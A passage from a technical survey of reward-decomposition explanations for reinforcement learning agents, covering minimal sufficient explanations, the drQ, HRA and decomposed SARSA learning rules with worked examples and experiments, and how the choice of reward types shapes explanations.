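There may be several smallest sets. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest sum, which the greedy procedure finds automatically. They break ties between equal advantages by lexicographic order. For example, if comfort and punctuality each contribute +4 and the only disadvantage is −3, either advantage is sufficient. The explanation includes comfort because it comes first alphabetically, so renaming the types could change the explanation. An interface could avoid a false impression by adding that punctuality would also have been enough.

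Erwig, Kumar and Fern, in *Explanations for Dynamic Programming*, use a looser notion of a short list. In their example of choosing between two holiday destinations, the winner scores 3 points lower on weather and 4 lower on food, but 8 higher on price. They call the total disadvantage, here 7 points, the barrier, and any set of advantages that outweighs it a dominator. A dominator is minimal if removing any one of its members would make it insufficient.

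A minimal dominator is not always the smallest one. Suppose the advantages are 6, 4 and 3 and the total disadvantage is 5. The 6 is sufficient alone. The 4 and the 3 also form a minimal dominator, because they add up to 7 and neither is enough by itself. Only the first set, which is smaller, satisfies the definition of MSX⁺.

### How short the lists are in practice

Erwig and colleagues introduced the MSX for their fruit collector in 2018, and it included only the chosen action's advantages. In one state, moving right was better than moving up because three types with advantages totaling 0.22 outweighed four disadvantages totaling 0.20. A single fruit location, worth 0.14, was enough to justify moving right rather than left, against disadvantages of about 0.12. They then measured the size of the MSX for every pair of actions under an optimal policy. It could range from zero to eight, but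 in the vast majority of cases it was one. This is good evidence that the MSX shortens explanations, though it comes from one small grid whose reward types are mostly separate fruits.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, extended the idea to agents that don't simply add up their predictions. Their agents predict features of the future, such as damage to each base in a strategy game, and a neural network combines the predictions into a Q-value. For each pair of actions, the researchers weight the differences in predicted features so that they add up to the Q gap, then apply the MSX to the results. One of their agents had 131 features, too many for a readable chart. In their Lunar Lander example, one feature was enough to justify firing the main engine rather than the left one, and another was enough to justify firing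 it rather than doing nothing.

Lin and colleagues also kept only the advantages, which left out useful information in one of their examples. In the strategy game, an agent faced a large attack on its bottom lane but added just one building there, and it lost. The MSX showed the damage the agent expected to inflict in the top lane. The full chart also showed that the agent had predicted a better defence of the bottom lane from the action it rejected. A developer looking for the mistake needs to see that disadvantage as much as the advantage, which is a good argument for showing MSX⁻.

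### Two repairs to the definition

The following two examples are worked out from the definition and don't come from Juozapaitis and colleagues. In the first, the differences are +5, +3 and −5, so $d=5$. The larger advantage only equals $d$, so MSX⁺ needs both advantages, and $v=8-3=5$. The disadvantages in MSX⁻ must add up to more than 5, but the only disadvantage is exactly 5, so no set satisfies the condition.

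This can happen only when $v=d$. MSX⁺ without its smallest member is insufficient, so $v$ is never larger than $d$, and if $v$ is smaller than $d$, all the disadvantages together exceed $v$. Exact equality is unlikely among a neural network's raw estimates, but more likely if the rewards are whole numbers or a program rounds the values before computing the sets.

The definition can be repaired by keeping the strict inequality and adding a rule that MSX⁻ contains all the disadvantages if $v=d$. In the example, MSX⁻ is then the −5, which correctly shows that the +5 alone would only have produced a tie. This repair is safer than letting MSX⁻ equal $v$, because $v$ is zero whenever one advantage is sufficient, and the empty set would meet that weaker condition. The second car's explanation would then omit its loss of progress.

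The second example has no disadvantages, only differences of +4 and +2. Therefore $d=0$, and MSX⁺ must add up to more than zero. The empty set adds up to exactly zero, so the formula selects the +4. Yet Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty in such a case, which indicates that the agent's Q-values are higher for the chosen action on every reward type. Erwig and colleagues likewise give these explanations a size of zero.

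The text and the formula agree if the definition includes a separate case that makes both sets empty when $d=0$. In that case, an interface should display a message that the action has no disadvantages, since a reader could mistake an empty chart for a missing explanation.

### The earlier version for planning

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea of a minimal sufficient explanation. "Factored" means that a list of variables describes each state. The paper's systems plan with a complete model of how actions change the state and follow a policy that is optimal for that model, rather than learning from experience. One system advises computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which two courses to take next. Another prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, and its explanations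 are for caregivers.

Khan and colleagues calculate the expected number of times the policy will reach situations that earn a particular reward. If this number is $\lambda$, with later visits discounted, and each visit earns $r$, these situations contribute $\lambda r$ to the Q-value. In a typical explanation, a student reads that the recommended courses are likely to lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times", and that no other choice has a higher number.

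An explanation includes some terms and omits others. For the omitted terms, Khan and colleagues assume the worst, that every visit earns the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$. Their shorter account, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, gives the value of an explanation $E$ as

$$V_E=\sum_{i\in E}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{j\notin E}\lambda_j r_{\min}.$$

If the reward has several variables, each one has its own minimum. The explanation is sufficient if $V_E$ is higher than the Q-value of every other action. To find the shortest sufficient explanation, the program includes terms in decreasing order of how much each would raise $V_E$, which is $\lambda(r-r_{\min})$.

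An invented example shows how this differs from the MSX. A student has two degree requirements left, worth 10 and 5 points, and gets no points for one that is not met.

| | First requirement | Second requirement | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended courses | 90% × 10 = 9 | 40% × 5 = 2 | 11 |
| Alternative courses | 60% × 10 = 6 | 70% × 5 = 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Difference | +3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

With only the first requirement in the explanation, $V_E$ is 9, which is below 9.5. The program therefore has to add the second requirement, even though the alternative courses do better on it. In the MSX, the first requirement is a sufficient advantage and the second is a disadvantage.

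Juozapaitis and colleagues say the earlier explanations are longer partly because of this pessimism. They argue that an explanation of an agent should use the values the agent predicted, because its preference is based on them. Erwig and colleagues give a second reason. An action may be better than one alternative because it is safer and better than another because it is faster, so an explanation that covers every alternative must include both safety and speed.

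If the reward variables serve as reward types, MSX⁺ is never larger than Khan and colleagues' explanation. Their pessimistic assumption puts the recommended action at least as far behind on each omitted type as it really is, so any set that passes their stricter test contains enough advantages to outweigh $d$. The whole MSX can still be longer because it also includes disadvantages. For example, if the alternative courses had only a 50% chance of meeting the first requirement, their Q-value would be 8.5. Khan and colleagues' explanation would then contain one term, and the MSX would still contain two types.

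In their own tests, the explanations were fairly short. Of 182 course recommendations, 134 needed one term and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. The 382 handwashing decisions needed between two and six terms out of 19. The course recommendations that needed two terms were closer decisions, in which the second-best action was worth on average 81% as much as the best, compared with 46% for those that needed one. We can't tell from these counts how much shorter an MSX would have been, because Erwig and colleagues measured MSXs on a different task.

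Erwig and colleagues also object that the older method in effect gives each state its own reward type, which limits it to small problems. This objection is fair for the method's basic form, but the factored version needs only one term for each value of each reward variable. It took about a second to explain decisions in the course-advising problem, which has 117.4 million states.

Khan and colleagues showed their course explanations to 37 students, three to each. In 59% of the 111 responses, students said they could understand the explanation without further information. In many of the other responses, they wanted the figures for other actions too. Students often asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so the researchers showed the same terms for the student's choice. The MSX suits this question better because its terms depend on which two actions are being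 compared.

### What the short list leaves out

The MSX omits the sizes of all entries outside its two sets, so a reader can't recover the Q gap. The van's MSX shows advantages of 5 and 3 and a disadvantage of 5.5, for a difference of 2.5, when the actual gap is 2.7. That is close only by luck. These three comparisons have exactly the same MSX:

| Advantages | Disadvantages | Q gap |
|---|---|---|
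| +5, +3, +1 | −5.5, −0.5, −0.3 | +2.7 |
| +5, +3, +2.9 | −5.5, −0.5, −0.3 | +4.6 |
| +5, +3 | −5.5, −2.4 | +0.1 |

In the last row, the agent barely prefers its action, and a small error in one estimate could reverse the choice. The MSX does not show this. The reader also cannot check that the advantages are sufficient, because that depends on $d$, and the MSX lists only some of the disadvantages. Printing $d$ and the Q gap beside the chart would solve both problems and add only two numbers, however many reward types there are.

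The selection also depends on the agent's reward, which may not match the reader's concerns. A difference of −0.3 is too small to enter the van's MSX whether it stands for tyre wear or for a slightly higher risk of injuring a pedestrian. A reader who cares about a particular type has to look it up in the full RDX. The length of the MSX also depends on how finely the designer divided the reward. A type can appear in the MSX without being a decisive cause of the choice.

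An MSX also leaves out every action except the two it compares. An MSX for the ring road over the town centre gives no reason for preferring the ring road to a country lane, which may save fuel but take much longer. Each foil needs its own MSX. Unlike RDXs, MSXs can't be added together to give further comparisons, because they omit entries that belong in the sum.

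## Learning component values that are true of the agent

The explanations so far all use component values, which an agent must learn from experience. The learning rule determines which policy those values describe. Research on reward decomposition uses three main rules: decomposed-reward Q-learning (drQ), the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) and decomposed SARSA. They differ only in which action the agent is assumed to take next, but that difference can make an explanation wrong.

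### One formula, three next actions

In the simplest setting, the agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of reward type, state and action. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ of each type and arrives in state $s'$. It doesn't yet know what rewards will follow, so it uses its current estimates for $s'$ instead. It then moves each entry for $s$ and $a$ part of the way towards a target:

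$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The target is the expression in square brackets, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. If the episode ends at $s'$, the target is just $r_c$. Juozapaitis and colleagues write all three rules as one algorithm in which only the next action $a'$ changes:

| Rule | Next action $a'$ for type $c$ | What $Q_c$ estimates |
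|---|---|---|
| drQ | The best action for the total, $\arg\max_{a}\sum_{k}Q_k(s',a)$ | Rewards of type $c$ under the greedy policy |
| HRA | The best action for type $c$ alone, $\arg\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)$ | Rewards of type $c$ under a policy that pursues only type $c$ |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent actually takes next | Rewards of type $c$ under the training policy, exploration included |

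Under every rule, the agent itself chooses the action with the highest total Q-value. During training it also explores, usually by taking a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. Explanations depend on this exploration, because an RDX compares the chosen action with one the agent would normally reject, and the agent can't estimate the value of an action it has never tried.

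The three rules are identical if $\gamma=0$, because the target then does not depend on the next action. One version of Lu and colleagues' work on the cube-picking robot ignores later rewards, so the choice of next action could not have distorted that version's results.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent in state $s_0$ can take action B, which ends the episode with treasure worth 8, or action A, which earns nothing and leads to state $s_1$. In $s_1$, action L ends the episode with gold worth 6, and action R ends it with treasure worth 5. There is no discounting. B is the best choice, because A can lead to at most 6.

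All three rules learn the same values for B, L and R, because no further action follows them. Only the values for A depend on the rule:

- With drQ, the agent compares the totals in $s_1$, which are 6 for L and 5 for R. It uses L for both reward types, so A is worth 6 in gold and 0 in treasure.
- With HRA, the gold estimate uses L and the treasure estimate uses R. A is therefore worth 6 in gold and 5 in treasure, although no single route collects both.
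- With decomposed SARSA, the result depends on how often the agent explores. If it takes R on 10% of its visits to $s_1$, A is worth $0.9\times6=5.4$ in gold and $0.1\times5=0.5$ in treasure.

| Rule | A: gold | A: treasure | A: total | B: total | Choice | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 | B | 8 |
| HRA | 6 | 5 | 11 | 8 | A | 6 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 5.4 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 8 | B | 8 |

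The HRA agent wrongly chooses A over B, and the mistake is not visible in its explanation. The RDX shows an advantage of 6 in gold and a disadvantage of 3 in treasure, but the agent will actually give up 8 in treasure, which is more than the gold is worth. With correct component values, this choice would have no MSX, because A's only advantage would not outweigh its disadvantage.

The SARSA agent chooses the right action, but the explanation of its choice is slightly wrong. Its RDX for B over A is −5.4 for gold and +7.5 for treasure, while the correct differences are −6 and +8. The error comes from the 0.5 in treasure, which the agent collects only when it explores. After training, it always acts greedily and never takes R.

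Exploration can also change a SARSA agent's choice when the decision is close. If the treasure at B were worth 5.95, the best plan would be to take A and then L, for a reward of 6. The SARSA agent would still value A at 5.9 and choose B.

### Why separately learned values mislead the agent

Russell and Zimdars identified this problem in 2003. They found that an agent built from subagents behaves optimally if each subagent learns by SARSA, but not if each learns by ordinary Q-learning. HRA later used ordinary Q-learning in this way, with reward types in place of subagents.

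Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difference to what each method assumes about control of the agent. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that a subagent will choose every action from the next step on, but no subagent has that control. In one of their tests, a simulated rabbit must find food and avoid a wolf. A food subagent trained with Q-learning values each step as if the rabbit will then take the shortest path to the food, even if that path passes the wolf. With SARSA, the subagent learns from what the whole rabbit does, including its detours.

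The resulting error is always in the same direction. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the order of two operations. HRA takes the best value for each type and then adds them up, whereas the agent can only add up the values for each action and then take the best:

$$\sum_c\max_a Q_c(s',a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_c Q_c(s',a).$$

The two sides are equal if one action is best for every type, and otherwise the left side is too high. In $s_1$, it is 11 instead of 6. This error raises the value of A, after which both prizes seem to be within reach, but it can't affect B, which ends the episode at once. HRA therefore tends to favour actions that postpone a choice between conflicting rewards.

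In extreme cases, the agent postpones the choice forever. Laroche and colleagues call a state where this can happen an attractor. In their example, the agent can go to either of two goals, which ends the episode, or do nothing. If the goals are worth 10 and 8 and $\gamma=0.9$, HRA values waiting at $0.9\times10+0.9\times8=16.2$, because it adds the two values as if the agent could reach both goals after a one-step delay. This is more than the 10 for going straight to the better goal, so the agent waits. The values are the same at every step, so it never earns anything.

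With these two goals, the agent waits for any discount factor above about 0.56, and most applications use a much higher one. This can also happen when the goals aren't equally attractive, and Laroche and colleagues note that adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. They prove that attractors cannot occur if no action is worse for any reward type than losing one turn. This condition may hold when an agent schedules separate jobs, but it fails in navigation, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Even without attractors, the agent may not behave optimally.

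### Why lowering exploration is not enough

Decomposed SARSA avoids these problems because it uses the same next action for every type. Its component values therefore describe one policy and add up correctly. Juozapaitis and colleagues object that the values describe the training policy, while the agent usually acts greedily after training.

Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that exploring less to fix this problem would make the explanations worse in another way. The explanations need accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those values only by trying the actions. In theory, exploration can decrease slowly enough for the agent to try every action infinitely often and still become greedy in the limit. With limited training, though, less exploration makes the estimates for rejected actions less accurate.

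With drQ, this compromise is unnecessary. The agent can take a random action to see where it leads, then update its estimates as if it will act greedily from there on. Methods that learn about one policy while following another are off-policy. HRA is off-policy too, but it learns about a different policy for each reward type.

Accounts of the 2003 method differ on which next action it uses. Juozapaitis and colleagues say it uses the action the agent takes while exploring. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, say it uses the action with the highest total, as drQ does. The two actions are the same if the agent doesn't explore.

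### What HRA was designed for

Van Seijen and colleagues built HRA for fast learning and accepted that its policy would generally not be the best. Besides the per-type rule, they tried a target that averages the component values over all possible next actions, which gives the values of a policy that moves at random. With this target, A in the two-step example would be worth 3 in gold and 2.5 in treasure, and the agent would correctly choose B. HRA did best with this target on the fruit-collecting task. The Ms. Pac-Man agent also used values for random movement and scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player.

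HRA's best-known results therefore don't show that the per-type rule in the table works well, or that the random-movement version is suitable for explanations. The random-movement version's component values describe a single policy and add up correctly, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. A chart of these values would show the rewards to expect if Ms. Pac-Man took one chosen step and then moved at random.

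### The convergence theorem for drQ

Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a method for teams of cooperating agents that Kok and Vlassis, in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, had proposed in 2004. They also supplied the first proof that it learns the right component values. The theorem applies to tables and uses the standard conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy

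$$\sum_t\alpha_t(s,a)=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t^2(s,a)<\infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the updates never become too small to correct a bad starting estimate. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to die out. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, then with probability 1

$$Q_c^{t}(s,a)\;\longrightarrow\;Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)\quad\text{for every } c,\ s\text{ and }a,$$

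where $Q_c^t$ is the estimate after $t$ updates. The result covers actions the agent would not choose as well as those it would, so every RDX converges to the correct one.

The proof begins with the totals. Adding up the drQ updates for all types gives

$$\sum_cQ_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\sum_cQ_c(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\sum_cr_c+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_cQ_c(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning update for the total reward, as Laroche and colleagues had already observed. The totals therefore converge to the optimal Q-values by the usual proof. For the same reason, splitting the reward doesn't change how a tabular drQ agent acts, given the same starting totals and experience.

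The component values are harder to handle because they can change a lot when the totals barely change. Early in training, the estimates in $s_1$ might be 4.9 for L and 5.0 for R, so the target for A is 0 in gold and 5.0 in treasure. If the estimate for L then rises to 5.1, the target becomes 5.1 in gold and 0 in treasure. The total target rises by only 0.1, but the gold target rises by 5.1.

These jumps stop once the totals are accurate enough. The true totals for L and R differ by 1, so when both estimates are within 0.5 of the truth, L stays ahead for good. The same happens in every state that has a single best action. From then on, the greedy policy is fixed, and each drQ update simply evaluates that policy for one reward type. Averaged over chance, the update is

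$$(T_cQ_c)(s,a)=R_c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q_c(s',\pi^*(s')),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. This operation is a contraction, which means that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If they differ by at most 10 and $\gamma=0.9$, they differ by at most 9 afterwards. Repeating it leads to the only set of values that it leaves unchanged, which is the correct component values of the optimal policy.

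By the theorem, a component value in plain drQ with a settled greedy policy equals the expected return of its reward type under that policy. This contradicts a remark by Fatemi and Tavakoli, who use the same choice of next action in a more general family of methods. They write that the value for a single reward channel has no meaning of its own, such as the expected return from that channel, and that only the sum of the values is meaningful. They are right that a component value doesn't solve the equation for the best policy for its own type.

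The theorem also assumes that every component value can depend on the full state. Laroche and colleagues studied systems in which each learner observes only part of the state, and found no general guarantee of convergence for the drQ choice of next action, because the agent's next action then depends on information the learner doesn't have. But limiting what each learner observes is one reason HRA learns fast. A designer who leaves the obstacles out of the fuel estimate's input, for example, may speed up learning but can no longer rely on the theorem.

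### What happens when two actions tie

The theorem refers to "the optimal policy", but there can be more than one. Suppose the treasure at R is worth 6, the same as the gold at L. Both actions are then optimal in $s_1$, and the total for A is 6 either way. The component values for A are 6 in gold and 0 in treasure if the agent takes L, and the reverse if it takes R.

The totals still converge, but tiny changes in the estimates can keep switching the greedy action, so it may never settle. The last part of the proof then no longer applies, and the component values for A could drift between the two answers or end up as a mixture of them.

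Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, examine this mixing in agents that break ties at random. In their example, two equally good actions lead to rewards of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), so the agent learns the average, (7, −3, −3), for the step before. The agent scores outcomes with a non-linear formula that gives 9 to each real outcome but only 5 to the average, so it rejects the best route for one that scores 7.

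They note that this can't happen to an agent that adds up its rewards or weights them linearly, because any mixture of two tied outcomes scores the same as either one. Here the sum is 1 in all three cases. Ties therefore don't harm a drQ agent's choices, but they can affect its explanations. A value of 3 in gold and 3 in treasure is correct for an agent that tosses a coin in $s_1$, but wrong for one that always turns left.

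Vamplew and colleagues suggest breaking ties in a fixed way, such as always taking the first action on the list. This works if the estimates are exactly equal, which is rare when rewards are random or the estimates come from a neural network. A more dependable method is to freeze the policy after training and then learn its component values from scratch, using the frozen policy's choice as the next action, so that the values describe a policy that no longer changes.

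Near-ties have a similar effect. Two training runs may produce agents with almost the same totals, but one agent goes for the gold and the other for the treasure. Their explanations will be very different, and both can be correct.

### The version for neural networks

Tables are impractical for large problems, so Juozapaitis and colleagues extended drQ to neural networks. Their method follows the deep Q-network, or DQN, which stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. DQN calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and updates this copy only occasionally so that the targets don't move every time the main network changes.

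Let $\theta_c$ be the current parameters for reward type $c$ and $\theta'_c$ those of the older copy. For a sample of $k$ stored steps, the method reduces the loss

$$L(\theta_c)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(y_{c,i}-Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\big)^2,$$

where the target and the next action are

$$y_{c,i}=r_{c,i}+\gamma\,Q_c(s'_i,a_i^{+};\theta'_c),\qquad a_i^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c).$$

If the episode ends at $s'_i$, the target is $r_{c,i}$. The action $a_i^{+}$ has no index $c$ because all reward types share it. The networks for different reward types may share their first layers.

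Replacing $a_i^{+}$ with a separate best action for each reward type gives the deep version of HRA. For decomposed SARSA, the researchers sampled the next action from the current exploration policy rather than using the action stored in memory, which an older policy might have chosen. In their experience, this worked at least as well as a traditional version of SARSA.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover neural networks. A network can make errors that a table wouldn't, and an error in one component value may be hidden by an opposite error in another, so experiments are needed to measure how accurate the learned values are.

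### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three methods in CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the correct component values exactly. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into the edge. There are four reward types:

| Reward type | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | −10 | Yes |
| Monster | −20 | Yes |
| Gold bars | +10 | No |
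| Treasure | +1 (upper) or +15 (lower) | Yes |

The penalty for the monster is −20 in the description of the experiment but −2 in the caption of the map. The best policy goes around a row of cliffs and along it to the lower treasure, avoiding the monster.

Each reward type had its own linear network, whose input marked the agent's cell. Such a network can store a separate value for every cell and action, just like a table, so a method's failure here could not be due to a network too simple for the task. The discount factor was 0.99, and $\varepsilon$ fell from 0.9 to 0.1 during training.

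The researchers measured the accuracy of the component values at various points in training. At each point, they extracted the agent's greedy policy, calculated its exact component values from the known rules of the grid, and took the average absolute difference between these and the learned values. This is a stronger test than checking the sum of the component values or the agent's score.

Agents trained with drQ or decomposed SARSA learned the best policy, and the average difference fell almost to zero. The agent trained with HRA failed to learn the best policy, and the difference remained large. The learning curves were averages over five runs. A version with random movement errors reportedly gave similar results.

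SARSA's good result is a little surprising, given the warning that exploration distorts its component values. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and four actions, an agent next to a cliff steps off it by accident about 2.5% of the time. Each such cell should add about −0.25 to the expected cliff penalty, even if the greedy agent would never fall. An average over the whole grid could easily hide errors of this size. The objection to decomposed SARSA is sound in principle, but CliffWorld gives little evidence that the distortion matters much in practice.

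### Gold that the agent never collects

In cell (3,4), directly below a treasure, the HRA agent moved right, into the wall, and stayed in the cell until the episode ended. The correct action was to move up and take the treasure.

The component values showed why. HRA's treasure estimates were similar to those of the other methods, but its gold estimates included an extra reward for each of the three actions that did not end the episode. The gold estimate for bumping into the wall was based on the agent then fetching the gold among the cliffs, while the treasure estimate was based on it then moving up to take the treasure. Moving up immediately would end the episode before the agent could reach the gold.

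This is the attractor problem again. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay lowers the treasure estimate by 1%, or at most 0.15 points. Any prediction of gold larger than this loss is enough to make the agent wait, and the comparison is the same at the next step.

An RDX for moving right over moving up would show a clear advantage in gold and a tiny disadvantage in treasure. A user would conclude that the agent was heading for the gold, when it was making no progress toward it. The chart helped the researchers because they knew the map and could see that the prediction was impossible. They argue that only the separate component values could fully reveal the inconsistency.

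### An agent that prefers to crash

HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where the drQ and SARSA agents learned to land safely. The HRA agent got steadily worse during training. It either rose until it left the screen or toppled over and fell to the ground.

The researchers examined a state shortly before a crash, in which the agent preferred doing nothing to firing an engine. According to the RDX, doing nothing would avoid penalties for fuel, high speed and loss of balance. The researchers concluded that the agent ended the episode early to escape further penalties, and attributed this to HRA treating each reward type separately.

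Conflicting assumptions about the next step may have contributed. The landing-bonus estimate assumes that the agent will fire the engine whenever a safe landing requires it, while the fuel estimate assumes that the agent will never fire it again. Doing nothing for one more step then seems to save fuel at no risk to the landing, as long as the craft can still recover. The same reasoning applies at each step, until the craft has little or no room for error.

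The drQ agent avoids this contradiction. If its greedy policy will fire the engine at the next step, both estimates include that action, so the fuel bar shows the predicted fuel penalty for the same landing as the bonus bar.

### Positive values for penalties

In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent also learned very large positive component values for some reward types that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. A sum of penalties can't be positive under any policy, so HRA's optimistic assumptions alone couldn't have caused this error.

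Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the problem to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's parameters. Adam adapts the size of its steps to recent gradients, and early in training this could push an estimate slightly above zero. Later updates used that estimate in their targets, so the error spread and grew. HRA may have made this worse because it uses the highest estimate for each reward type, which tends to select positive errors, whereas drQ selects an action by its total across types.

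Fuel cost would be a more convincing example than the speed penalty, since firing an engine never earns a reward. In the standard simulator, the shaping reward for speed is positive whenever the craft slows down, so the correct expected sum for a fast-moving craft can be positive. The researchers modified the simulator and describe the speed penalty as purely negative, which may be accurate for their version.

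Their discovery suggests a simple check that doesn't require the correct component values. If the rewards of a type always lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the task can continue indefinitely, its component values must satisfy

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;Q_c(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a penalty is between −1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.99, its Q-value must lie between −100 and 0. If episodes can end early, the range must include zero, as it does here. Checking learned values against this range would have caught the positive penalties, but not the imaginary gold in CliffWorld, because gold can have a positive value. A single total Q-value would have hidden the positive penalties, because a total that includes a landing bonus can correctly be positive.

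### HRA in current work

HRA is still in use despite these results. At least one user study of reward bars used HRA agents, and recent work on robot learning often cites the method. But a citation alone isn't enough to tell whether a system's component values are wrong, because some newer systems keep HRA's separate estimates while choosing the next action differently.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, train robot arms with one value estimate for completing the task and another for grasping. They call this HRA, but both estimates use the next action from the robot's own policy, so neither is calculated as if later actions would be chosen for its reward alone. The system is an actor-critic agent, with one part that chooses actions and another that evaluates them. It picked up and placed a banana in 90% of trials,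 compared with 60% for an earlier system, and moved a metal pot in 55% of trials, compared with none for the earlier system. Other changes to the training may also have contributed to these gains.

Even if the two estimates used the same next action, they would need careful interpretation as explanations, because the task estimate also includes a bonus for varying the gripper's choices to encourage exploration. A bar labelled "task" would therefore combine expected success with a reward for randomness.

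*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also adopts HRA, with a separate value function for each part of a robot's reward. It uses PPO, a training method whose value functions normally estimate the returns of the current policy. If they do so here, HRA's conflicting assumptions don't arise either. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) split a value by the intermediate goals on a planned route and evaluate every part under the same policy. They cite Juozapaitis and colleagues to support the claim that the sum of such parts remains valid when the agent learns off-policy.

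Even when a system uses the per-type rule, an RDX correctly shows which estimates favoured the chosen action, because the agent adds up those component values and chooses the action with the highest total. In the two-step example, the HRA agent chose A because it estimated 6 in gold and 5 in treasure. The RDX is wrong only as a forecast, since the agent will collect no treasure.

A developer can separate these two questions as with ties, by freezing the HRA agent's policy and relearning its component values. For the two-step example, the new chart would show 6 in gold for A and 8 in treasure for B. The original chart shows why the agent chose A, and the new one would show that B would have earned more.

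## Choosing the reward types

A chart of Q-values only has bars for the reward types that the designer kept separate, so it can leave out the reason a user is looking for even when every value is accurate. If the designer of a delivery van's reward combined fuel and tolls into one type called "costs", no chart can show the expected spending on fuel alone. Milani and colleagues call the person who divides the reward into types the explanation designer.

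Grimm and Singh (2019) point out in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* that there is an "endless array" of ways to split a reward into types that add up to the same total. Some of these splits tell the user nothing new, such as giving each of $n$ types an equal share of every reward, or giving the whole reward to one type and nothing to the rest.

### One choice, three explanations

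The van's choice of the ring road over the town centre shows how much an explanation depends on how the reward is split into types. The examples below apply the definition of the MSX and don't come from a published study. Each row describes the same choice.

| Split | Advantages | Disadvantages | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ | Q gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Punctuality +5, crash penalty +3, comfort +1 | Fuel −5.5, tolls −0.5, tyre wear −0.3 | Punctuality, crash penalty | Fuel | +2.7 |
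| Punctuality split in two | Crash penalty +3, morning punctuality +2.5, afternoon punctuality +2.5, comfort +1 | Fuel −5.5, tolls −0.5, tyre wear −0.3 | Crash penalty, both kinds of punctuality | Fuel, tolls | +2.7 |
| Punctuality merged with fuel | Crash penalty +3, comfort +1 | Running costs −0.5, tolls −0.5, tyre wear −0.3 | Crash penalty | Running costs | +2.7 |

In the second row, the designer records morning and afternoon deliveries separately. The advantages still have to outweigh 6.3 points of disadvantages. The crash penalty and one kind of punctuality together reach only 5.5, so MSX⁺ grows from two types to three. MSX⁻ grows as well, because it must exceed the just-insufficient advantage, which is now 5.5, and fuel only equals it. The short explanation now has five reasons instead of three, and the crash penalty has replaced punctuality as the largest advantage.

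In the third row, the designer combines fines for late deliveries and the price of fuel into one reward type, "running costs". The +5 and the −5.5 become a single −0.5, and the crash penalty alone outweighs all the disadvantages. A user would learn that the van takes the ring road because it is safer, although the running costs are slightly higher. This is true, but it hides the largest trade-off in the decision, which is between fines and fuel.

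If the van learned with drQ, its choice stays the same, because drQ selects actions only by their total Q-values. With HRA, the choice can change. In the two-step example with gold and treasure, merging the two types would turn HRA into ordinary Q-learning and correct its choice.

Requiring the reward types to sum to the total reward also doesn't prevent absurd splits. A reward function could add 6 points to the fuel reward when the van takes the ring road and subtract 6 from the toll reward. If the van faces this choice only once, the RDX would show +0.5 for fuel and −6.5 for tolls, as if the longer road saved fuel. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the labels with what happens on the road.

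### Terms already in the reward code

The simplest source of reward types is the reward function's code. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues used eight simulated control tasks whose code already added up separate reward terms. They passed those terms to the agent without changing the tasks or the total rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives damage to enemies and damage to allies as natural types for a strategy game.

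These types have the advantage that the agent learns from them, but programmers write them to train agents, so they may not suit a reader. The standard Lunar Lander reward has five natural parts, one of which is shaping. Because Juozapaitis and colleagues divided shaping further, they could see that it dominated the agent's choices and that speed and distance from the pad were responsible. MacGlashan and colleagues also gave each leg's contact with the ground its own type, which probably helps only someone investigating a lopsided landing.

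The learning algorithm can add a type that isn't in the reward code. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and treated this bonus as another reward type. A user who sees the bar for this bonus needs to know that it comes from the training method, not the task.

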